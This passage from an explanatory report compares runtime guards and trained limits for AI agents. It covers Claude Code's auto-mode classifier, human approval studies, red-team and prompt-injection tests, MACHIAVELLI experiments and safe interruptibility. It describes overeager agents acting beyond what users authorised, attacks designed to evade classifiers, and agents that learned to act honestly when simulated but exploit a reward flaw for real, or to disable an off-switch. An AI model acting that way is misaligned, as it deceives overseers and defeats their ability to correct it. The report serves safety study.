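Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other. Ray uses a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show how far any judge could improve on this. For given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate. A guard achieves it by blocking whenever this ratio is high enough:

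P(information | forbidden) / P(information | acceptable)

No combination of judges that use the same information can do better than the best possible rule based on that information. More information can't make the best possible rule worse, but it can make a real judge worse if the judge handles it badly.

Requiring a second judge to approve as well can reduce misses but tends to add false blocks. In Jing and colleagues' tests on the access-control requests, the best model made one wrong approval and ten wrong denials. When they added a second model as a reviewer, it removed the wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests.

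A guard can also have a low miss rate because it is broken. In one run, Jing and colleagues asked a small model to explain its decisions in a structured format. The guard allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations, but it blocked 58 of them only because the model's answer was unreadable. It also allowed just 10 of the 80 lawful operations. After they forced the answers into a readable format, the guard still allowed no forbidden operations and allowed 71 lawful ones.

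### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic feared that many users had stopped reading them. Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives most of these decisions to a classifier. It is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to *Permission modes* in the Claude Code documentation.

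Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, it may misjudge what a resource is or who owns it, it may follow instructions someone planted in a file or web page it reads (prompt injection), or it may have a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the classifier for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, though blocking the action works whatever the cause.

Each action passes through up to three tiers:

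1. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead, as does anything the user's own settings allow. Auto mode suspends settings so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Changes to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review and undo them with version control.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

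The first two tiers are fixed rules, so auto mode uses judgement only where those rules don't settle the matter.

The classifier is itself a language model and works in two stages. It first gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions clear the first stage, which saves computation. Because the second stage runs only on flagged actions, it can release an action that was wrongly flagged but can't catch one that the first stage wrongly let through.

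Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by what it would do, however the agent has worded it. The classifier must treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and must treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission. More than twenty default rules cover what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, disabling logs, searching for usable credentials and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. Operators can edit these rules and list the services they trust.

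Auto mode also checks work that one agent delegates to another. The second agent treats the first one's instruction as the user's request, so every step it takes towards that goal would look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the agent hands it over and the work at the end. This partly addresses Armstrong's subagent problem, but it covers only agents that Claude Code starts in the normal way.

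### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands it issues and their details). Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved something. It also removes tool output, which is where prompt injections arrive. Ray's results suggest that misleading text is a real risk. Adding one short misleading phrase to the text that judges read raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges he tested.

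Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. Including the explanations and tool outputs made it worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic has since added some context from sources it considers safer. The classifier now receives the project's standing instructions, and when a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code first checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

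*Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses a language model as the approver. After the system runs a command, the approver reads the conversation, shortened tool outputs and a report of what the command did. The system keeps the changes only if the approver allows them. This resembles Tether, with a language model in place of fixed rules. The approver is instructed to treat everything it reads as evidence and obey none of it, but this protects it only to the extent that it follows those instructions.

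### What happens after a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. If the block was a mistake, the agent can therefore usually continue the task after one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user.

When a run had no user to ask, the March version ended it once it reached either limit. The current version still blocks the action but lets the agent keep working. This is more convenient, but it weakens what Anthropic had described as the backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want.

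A user can lift many blocks by naming the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier looks for these limits in the conversation each time it checks an action, so a limit is lost if the software drops the message containing it to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee that a limit will hold.

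### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later.

| | Real calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
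| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false blocks from 850 in 10,000 to 40, but it also releases about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. This is probably a good trade for people who would otherwise switch the checks off, but a bad one on a server where a single deletion could destroy ten years' work. The 17% is imprecise. It represents about nine actions out of 52, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

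In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the user had only approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

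Anthropic considered auto mode much better than running without checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

### Tests with unstated permissions

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. It tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear, and auto mode let through 81% of the forbidden actions. Over a third of the actions that changed something fell in the second tier and never reached the classifier. Of those that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of the forbidden ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's result to the kind of task, and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

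In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why. The checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code let through 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. They were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from some experiments without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. No judge could reliably apply an unstated rule, though a cautious one could ask. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence stating the scope to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

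| Product | Missed before | Missed after | Falsely blocked before | Falsely blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The "before" figures differ from those above because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice.)

Both errors fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. The agents also behaved better. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the scope stated in one sentence from the user, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Yang and colleagues took these sentences from the benchmark's answers. Real users would write less reliable ones, because they forget things and get them wrong.

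Two kinds of error remained. In a separate test with a common checking procedure and several models, stating the scope cut misses to 9%, and adding tool outputs cut them to 2%. This counts against Anthropic's decision to remove tool outputs. However, Anthropic removes them to keep injected text away from the checker, and Yang and colleagues didn't test injected text. In a different kind of error, Codex's checker approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk, mostly on the grounds that they were small or reversible.

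### How well people review

A person who approves commands also relies on judgement, and so has a miss rate and a false-block rate. The evidence that routine prompts prevent harm is poor, although human approval is often treated as the safe option. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave the command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both). Researchers call the underlying problem approval fatigue, in which people who face hundreds of prompts stop reading them.

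Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. Plans may need more correction, but they also come less often and are easier to understand than a line of code.

Anthropic tested human review directly, by having a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the following breakdown:

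| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the number of dangerous commands that got through from 116, with the classifier alone, to 110. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

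The study has several limitations. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own files. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each faced only one dangerous command, and it was an obvious one, so the study didn't test how people would do on the cases that are hard for the classifier, where the user seems to have consented. Still, these limitations would have to be severe to account for the whole gap of 75 percentage points.

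Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged.

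For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review at all. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the study, because reviewing three important changes a day is very different from clicking through a sixtieth permission prompt.

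### Guards under deliberate attack

Most of these tests involve agents that make honest mistakes, but Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with attacks it had designed to get past the classifier. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the systems it protects, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had studied some of these attacks, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic had not studied.

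Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models with no extra safeguards, so the guard had almost nothing to stop. The effect of a guard is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where automatic review cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code users, but wanted more independent confirmation.

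### Demanding a 5% miss rate

An operator might prefer to choose an acceptable miss rate first and set the threshold to match. Ray tried this with 23 judges. Each judge scored 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary requests and 35 were attackers' goals. Ray repeatedly split the instructions in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

The method, called conformal calibration, ranks the n forbidden examples by score. To keep the expected miss rate at or below δ, it places the threshold at the k-th lowest score, where

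k = (n + 1) · δ, rounded down

Half of the data contains about 17 forbidden examples. For a limit of 5%, k is (17 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No score is low enough, so the guard has to block everything. This happened with all 23 judges.

The reason is the small number of forbidden examples, not the quality of the judges. If the next forbidden action resembles the previous 17, it is equally likely to land in any of 18 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 18 (5.6%) chance of scoring below all the others. That is already over the 5% limit. The method needs at least 19 forbidden examples to support that limit. By the same formula, Anthropic's 52 overeager actions could support a limit as low as about 2%.

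The judges' weaknesses matter more at looser limits. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of the forbidden instructions but blocked 78% of the acceptable ones. The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling past ones, and an attacker has a strong incentive to make them different.

### A guard inside a working agent

Ray then tested judges as guards for a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. The agent completed 949 episodes without a guard and 949 with each of two guards. The heavier guard used a 3-billion-parameter model and a low threshold, and the lighter one used a 7-billion-parameter model and a higher threshold.

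| | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45 | 0% | 0.254 |
| Lighter guard | 30 | 12% | 0.243 |
| Heavier guard | 4 | 78% | 0.180 |

The heavier guard stopped most attacks, largely by preventing the agent from acting at all. If a guard blocked 78% of calls at random, and each attack needed one call, about 10 of the 45 attacks would get through. The guard's judgement about which calls to block may therefore explain only a modest part of the fall to 4 successful attacks. In the office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a guard, yet the heavier guard cut task success from 0.264 to 0.163. The lighter guard had little effect on task success, but its effect on attacks could have been due to chance.

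Ray reran 389 of the episodes to compare the same task and attack with and without a guard. The heavier guard stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when the guard was on. For the lighter guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. When a guard blocks one call, the agent tries something else, which sometimes leads it into a different attack.

### Why a static test doesn't predict the result

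Most miss rates come from static tests, in which a judge scores a fixed list of actions. In one such test, Gemma-2-9B gave a randomly chosen forbidden instruction a higher score than an acceptable one about 81% of the time. But when Ray used it as a guard on the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls and lowered task success from 0.41 to 0.33. Successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, a difference that could easily be chance.

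Ray proved that better data alone can't close this gap. For example, two agents might each take two steps. The first step is forbidden half the time, but the judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't distinguish forbidden steps from acceptable ones. If the guard allows the first step, both agents' next step is always acceptable. If the guard blocks it, one agent's next step is still acceptable, but the other's is forbidden half the time.

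Without a guard, the two agents behave identically and the judge's scores are identical, so no amount of data from unguarded runs could distinguish them. But a guard that must let nothing forbidden through needs to block only the first step for one agent and both steps for the other. On average, it blocks 0.5 acceptable actions per run for the first agent and 1.0 for the second.

On the shared server, a guard might correctly block an agent from deleting a colleague's archive. Whether the archive survives then depends on what the agent does next. One agent might ask the colleague, while another might look for a different way to free the same space.

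Ray therefore recommends running the same tasks with the guard on and off, and reporting both task success and violations. Anthropic's 17% and 0.4% come from recorded actions, so they don't measure how often an agent switches to something safer after auto mode blocks its first attempt, or how often its next attempt gets through.

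## The same limit imposed in training and at runtime: the MACHIAVELLI experiments

Li and Shi's results on penalties in training are hard to compare with Anthropic's on auto mode, because the tasks, the agents and the definitions of harm all differ. A fair comparison would apply both kinds of limit to the same tasks. For limits on power, the closest available comparison uses MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games.

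### How the games score power

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan (2026) describes in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than 570,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. It earns points for achievements chosen by the story's author, such as getting married or defeating an unscrupulous plotter. GPT-4 labelled the scenes for deception, killing, stealing and other harms, but the agent never receives these labels.

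The labels also cover four ways of exerting power: physical effects, economic effects, social influence, and effects on people's well-being. The benchmark adds these up over a whole playthrough, averages over several playthroughs, and compares the result with an agent that picks actions at random:

power score = 100 × (power exerted by the agent) / (power exerted by a random agent)

A random agent therefore scores 100, and a lower score means more restraint.

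Pan distinguishes the resources an agent holds, the influence it could have and the power it exercises, and the benchmark measures only the last. An agent on the server that took the administrator credential but never used it would add little to such a score. The score is also a total, so an agent that stays in a game longer has more chances to raise it.

### A penalty on action values and a reweighting of choices

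In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of limit on ten of the games. They started with an unrestrained agent, which learns each game with points as its only reward. It favours actions with a high Q(s, a), the expected future points from taking action a in state s.

For the trained limit, they used Pan's "artificial conscience", a language model fine-tuned to recognise immoral acts, harm to others' well-being, and power-seeking. While the agent is learning, each kind of harm k lowers the value of an action:

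Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σₖ λₖ · 1[ hₖ(s, a) > cₖ ]

Here hₖ is the model's harm score, cₖ is a threshold, and the bracket equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Pan set λ to 1 for immorality and for harm to well-being, and to 2 for power. The penalty is flat, so an action just over the threshold is penalized as much as a disastrous one.

The runtime method leaves the finished, unrestrained agent alone and adds separate classifiers, one for each behaviour. Classifier i gives every available action a score Cᵢ(a), and the software combines these scores with the agent's own preferences:

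P_classifier(a) = (1/N) · Σᵢ softmax( sᵢ · Cᵢ(a) )

π(a) = (1 − w) · P_agent(a) + w · P_classifier(a)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and P_agent is the softmax of the agent's Q-values. The sign sᵢ is −1 to discourage a behaviour and +1 to encourage it. The weight w runs from 0, where only the agent's Q-values determine the action probabilities, to 1, where only the classifiers do. This method is a judging guard, although it changes an action's probability instead of blocking it.

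### Results on ten games

Points are a percentage of all the points available in a game.

| Agent | Points | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained | 29.67 | 163.67 |
| Penalty in training | 27.65 | 106.31 |
| Runtime, weight 0.2 | 19.2 | 103.1 |
| Runtime, weight 0.5 | 15.6 | 96.4 |
| Runtime, weight 1 | 11.9 | 87.9 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |

The runtime method can reduce the agent's power further, but the trained penalty preserves far more of its skill. The unrestrained agent scores 17.7 points and 63.7 units of power above the random agent. The trained penalty removed 90% of this extra power and kept 89% of the extra points. A runtime weight of 0.5 removed all of the extra power but kept only 20% of the extra points. At full runtime weight, the agent plays no better than chance because its choices no longer depend on points.

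More accurate classifiers would not fix this. Mujtaba and colleagues also ran an "oracle" that avoids harm using the correct labels, and it earned only 13.1 points.

The paper concludes that its method behaves more ethically than the agent trained with a penalty, and highlights a 67.3-unit cut in power at weight 0.5. Both statements fit the table, and the paper acknowledges the loss of points. But the 67.3-unit cut is relative to the unrestrained agent. Compared with the penalty-trained agent, the runtime method cuts power by only about 10 more units and scores 12 points lower, a loss equal to about three quarters of the penalty-trained agent's lead over a random agent. The trained penalty therefore did better here for anyone who needs the task done.

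### Why the runtime agents played so badly

The loss of points comes largely from the formula. Mixing two sets of probabilities is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide whether the agent or the classifiers choose the action. Suppose a scene offers four harmless actions, and the agent gives the best one a probability of 100% while the classifiers give each 25%. At weight 0.5, the agent then takes the best action only 62.5% of the time, although there was no harm to prevent. If the agent instead gives a harmful action a probability of 100%, it still takes that action about half the time.

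In another experiment, Mujtaba and colleagues ran the unrestrained agent with the classifiers' signs flipped to encourage harm and power-seeking.

| Weight | Points, discouraging harm | Points, encouraging harm | Power, discouraging | Power, encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.67 | 29.67 | 163.67 | 163.67 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 103.1 | 108.8 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 98.9 | 111.1 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 94.8 | 112.8 |
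| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 89.9 | 112.9 |

The agent lost almost as many points when the classifiers encouraged harm, so restraint can't be the main reason for the loss. Encouraging the agent to seek power also cut its power, from 163.67 to 108.8 at weight 0.2. About nine tenths of the fall at that weight therefore happens whether the classifiers encourage or discourage power-seeking. The direction changes power by only 6 units at weight 0.2 and 23 at weight 0.8. Most of the headline reduction seems to come from diluting the skilled agent's choices. Dilution can't explain the trained penalty's result in the same way, because that agent still played well.

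Overman and Bayati also tested their runtime guard on MACHIAVELLI. The guard subtracts a penalty from each action's score and picks the action with the highest result. If the overseers have no concerns about any action, the agent takes its first choice. The guard substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward.

### What makes the comparison imperfect

The two methods used different classifiers. The penalty relied on an older language model that covered three broad kinds of harm, while the runtime method used newer models trained on narrower behaviours. The newer model for social influence caught 87% of the relevant choices, but its published scores imply that about six in seven of the choices it flagged were false positives. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the classifiers rather than from whether the limit acted in training or at runtime.

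The runtime agents also had an easier task. Mujtaba and colleagues steered each one on a single behaviour and averaged the power scores over several such agents, whereas the penalty had to reduce all three kinds of harm at once. When they steered agents against pairs of behaviours, violations still fell overall.

The scores vary widely between games. For social influence, the unrestrained agent averaged 167 with a standard deviation of 175, so a few games probably account for much of its excess. Pan found a much smaller effect on a larger set of 30 games, where the same kind of penalty cut power only from 108 to 106, while reward fell from 35.2 to 33.3. The penalty reduced performance only slightly in both studies, but they differ on how much it restrained the agent.

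All these agents are small and old by current standards, and each learned a single game over 50,000 steps, whereas developers now train one general model for many uses. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data to traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. In 44 of 53 separate evaluations, including MACHIAVELLI, which was not part of the training, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data. This makes it less likely that trained restraint works only when developers test a model on the same game they trained it on.

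The experiments are also set in fiction. The games often reward ruthlessness, and Pan chose the 30 test games because points and harm went together in them. An agent may behave better or worse in deployment than it does in a story. For example, it may lie to a character but not to a customer.

### Adjusting and reversing the restraint

The main advantage of the runtime method is that an operator can change w, or choose a different behaviour to discourage, without retraining the agent. It used the same classifiers in all ten games, while the training penalty required a new agent for each game and would require another for each new setting of λ. This flexibility is useful when organisations disagree about what is acceptable, or when a developer discovers after training that the penalty targeted the wrong behaviour.

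Mujtaba and colleagues had the second case in mind when they tried to undo the trained restraint. They took the penalty-trained agents and used the classifiers to encourage the behaviour that training had discouraged. These are the scores at a weight of 0.8, with the random agent again at 100:

| Behaviour | Penalty-trained | The same agent, pushed towards harm | Unrestrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 102 | 163 | 162 |
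| Intending harm | 114 | 164 | 172 |
| Deception | 98 | 162 | 142 |
| Unfairness | 121 | 108 | 172 |
| All power | 106 | 114 | 164 |

Killing and deception returned to or exceeded the unrestrained agent's level, and intended harm came close to it. Power rose only slightly, which may be because it is hard to raise. In the earlier test, even the unrestrained agent scored only about 113 when pushed towards power. Unfairness fell, probably because its classifier was the least accurate, at 67%.

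The experiment left the agent's parameters unchanged, so it would behave as before without the classifiers. But at a weight of 0.8, the classifiers determine four choices in five, and the agent's own restraint has little effect. Whoever controls the software between a model and its actions can therefore override the model, whether to make its behavior better or worse.

The extent of that control depends on what the software can do. Here it could select any action on the list, including one the agent would never have picked. A guard that can only refuse cannot do this. An attacker who took over the owner check on the server could let deletions through or block them all, but could not make a restrained agent delete the archive. That is a good reason to build guards that can only block, wherever they don't need to choose actions.

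### Shields and constrained training on the same tasks

Other direct comparisons come from simulated driving and robotics, where researchers have tested shields against constrained reinforcement learning. The shield of Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, multiplies probabilities instead of mixing them:

π⁺(a) = P(safe | a) · π(a) / Σ_b P(safe | b) · π(b)

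The sum runs over all available actions b. The agent's preferences don't change if every action is safe, and an action that is certainly unsafe gets a probability of zero. The MACHIAVELLI formula has neither property.

The agent must cross a simulated city without running into pedestrians. When it picks a direction, the shield estimates the chance of reaching the next intersection safely, and these estimates improve with experience. On a map where the agent sometimes repeats its last move instead of making the one it chose, agents trained with each method learned to reach the goal almost optimally. The shielded agent committed 80% fewer violations than one trained with the Lagrangian method, and 79% fewer than one with a penalty in its reward. When the safety estimates were learned in advance, it committed 99% fewer violations than either.

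On a larger map, the shield cut violations by 83% compared with the Lagrangian method. An agent with no penalty also learned to reach the goal there, but no agent did with any of the six penalty sizes that Ascari and colleagues tried. These figures count violations during training, with the shield on, so they measure how safely the agents learned, not how restrained they were afterwards.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) measured safety at the end of training on ten control tasks. Before each action, the paper's shield predicts whether a simple backup controller could still return the system to a known safe region. If not, the backup takes over. The comparison includes the Lagrangian method and CPO, another form of constrained training. Each cell gives the reward, with the probability of staying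 safe in brackets.

| Task | Shield | CPO | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 30.7 (100%) | 152.0 (98%) | 171.0 (81%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91.3 (100%) | −30.4 (99.5%) | 73.2 (88%) |
| Steer past a badly placed obstacle | 22.9 (100%) | 15.3 (94%) | 34.2 (0%) |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | 1000 (100%) | 1005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

The shielded agent stayed safe on all ten tasks, while CPO did so on two and the Lagrangian method on one. Shielding sometimes sharply reduced reward, as in the pole task, where the shielded agent earned a fifth of CPO's reward. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, the shielded agent was safe and more successful than the same two methods in every case study.

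These results reverse the MACHIAVELLI ranking, but Goodall and Belardinelli warn that the comparison is uneven because the shield starts with a backup controller and a safe region that the constrained methods lack. In the hopping task, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller, not the learned policy, earned all the reward. Safety in these tasks also means staying within limits on position or speed, which a program can check, whereas a guard in MACHIAVELLI has to judge whether a line of dialogue is manipulative.

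The agent also depended on its shield for safety. When Goodall and Belardinelli ran the learned policy without the shield, it was still unsafe at the end of training.

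## How a trained limit and a runtime guard affect each other

An agent that trains behind a guard may learn to hold back, but it may also learn to avoid the guard or act as though the guard weren't there. Which of these it learns depends a lot on how the training algorithm treats actions that the guard has changed.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe this situation as a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that whatever action the agent chooses is the one that happens. The modified version adds a function:

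P_A(a | π, s)

P_A is the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. With the owner check on the server, P_A is zero for deleting the colleague's archive, however likely the policy is to choose that action. P_A can also depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who first tests the agent in a simulation and stops it if it misbehaves there.

### What the agent learns from a blocked action

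Suppose the agent starts each training run by choosing between the shared server and a spare machine. The spare machine has no guard, and the agent can earn 4 points there. On the shared server, A (deleting its own files) earns 6 and B (deleting the archive as well) earns 10. But a guard replaces nine in ten attempts at B with doing nothing, which earns 0, so an attempt at B earns 1 on average. The agent would earn the most by going to the shared server and choosing A.

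Many algorithms learn a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step they move Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · (value of the next state)

where a is the action that took effect. Q-learning and two versions of an algorithm called Sarsa differ only in how they fill in the last term. Here is what each would learn, with no discounting:

| Algorithm | Value it uses for the next state | Value of going to the shared server | What the agent does | Average reward |
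|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | That of the best action there | 10 | Goes there and attempts B | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | That of the action the policy chose | 10 | Goes there and attempts B | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | That of the action that took effect | 1 | Goes to the spare machine | 4 |
| Direct reward maximisation | None (it compares the total reward of whole policies) | 6 | Goes there and chooses A | 6 |

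When the guard turns B into doing nothing, Q-learning counts the step as doing nothing. Its estimate for B comes only from the attempts the guard allowed, so the estimate stays at 10 and the agent keeps trying B. Empirical Sarsa also values B at 10, but it learns that visits to the shared server usually end with nothing done, so it avoids the server.

The result changes if developers record the action the agent proposed instead of the one that took effect. Q-learning would then assign a value of 1 to proposing B, because the guard is now part of the environment, and the agent would switch to A.

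An agent that takes the guard into account can learn to deceive it. Langlois and Everitt tested this with an agent that could do a task for real or in a simulation. In the real task, the agent earned 2 points for honest work and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, it earned 0 and 1. Before any real task, a supervisor simulated the agent. If the agent exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task and deducted 3 points.

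Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced agents that tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and got caught. Empirical Sarsa produced agents that chose the simulated task, where nobody intervened. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for policies with high reward, found the plan with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt write that the agents that earned the least reward are arguably the most preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

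An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions, and so doesn't learn to resist interruption, may also fail to learn to avoid damaging itself. In a gridworld with an off-switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms disabled it. In another gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

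### Safe interruptibility

The result for Q-learning extends earlier work on interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes in the warehouse. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

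They model an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

executed policy(a | s) = θI(s) · π_stop(a | s) + (1 − θI(s)) · π(a | s)

The function I(s) determines where interruptions occur, π_stop is what the agent must do when interrupted, such as stand still, and θ is the probability that an interruption takes effect. An algorithm is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task, so that the agent eventually acts as if people will never interrupt it again, however often they have done so before.

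The probability θ has to start below 1. If the guard on the server stopped every attempt at B, the agent would never observe the result of B, and Q-learning would never update its estimate of B's value. But θ also has to approach 1, or people could never rely on the interruptions. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the steps so far and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller c makes failures rarer, but the agent then learns more slowly about the actions that interruptions prevent. Because some interruptions fail, this kind of learning should be done in a simulation rather than on a server that holds the only copy of an archive.

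The proof for Q-learning also assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, even as it chooses to explore less and less. Under these conditions, Q-learning is safely interruptible but ordinary Sarsa isn't. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by having it learn from the action its policy would have chosen. This is the "virtual" version in the table.

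They also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

Sometimes people want an agent to plan for an interruption. If an operator stops the server agent at 2 a.m. every night, the agent shouldn't start moving a database at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong note that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

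These findings are hard to apply to language models, which usually learn through policy-gradient methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Langlois and Everitt tried one such method, REINFORCE, and found that it behaved differently from all the other methods they tested. They left the explanation to future work, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of this kind can easily be made safely interruptible.

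### Training behind a guard, then removing it

A mask is a simple guard that sets the probability of certain actions to zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) illustrates its effect on what a policy-gradient agent learns, using an example with four equally likely actions. Masking the third raises the probability of each of the others from 25% to 33%. If the agent then takes the first action and earns a point, training pushes the scores behind the four actions by 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. This step doesn't directly change the masked action's score, so any inclination towards that action can remain.

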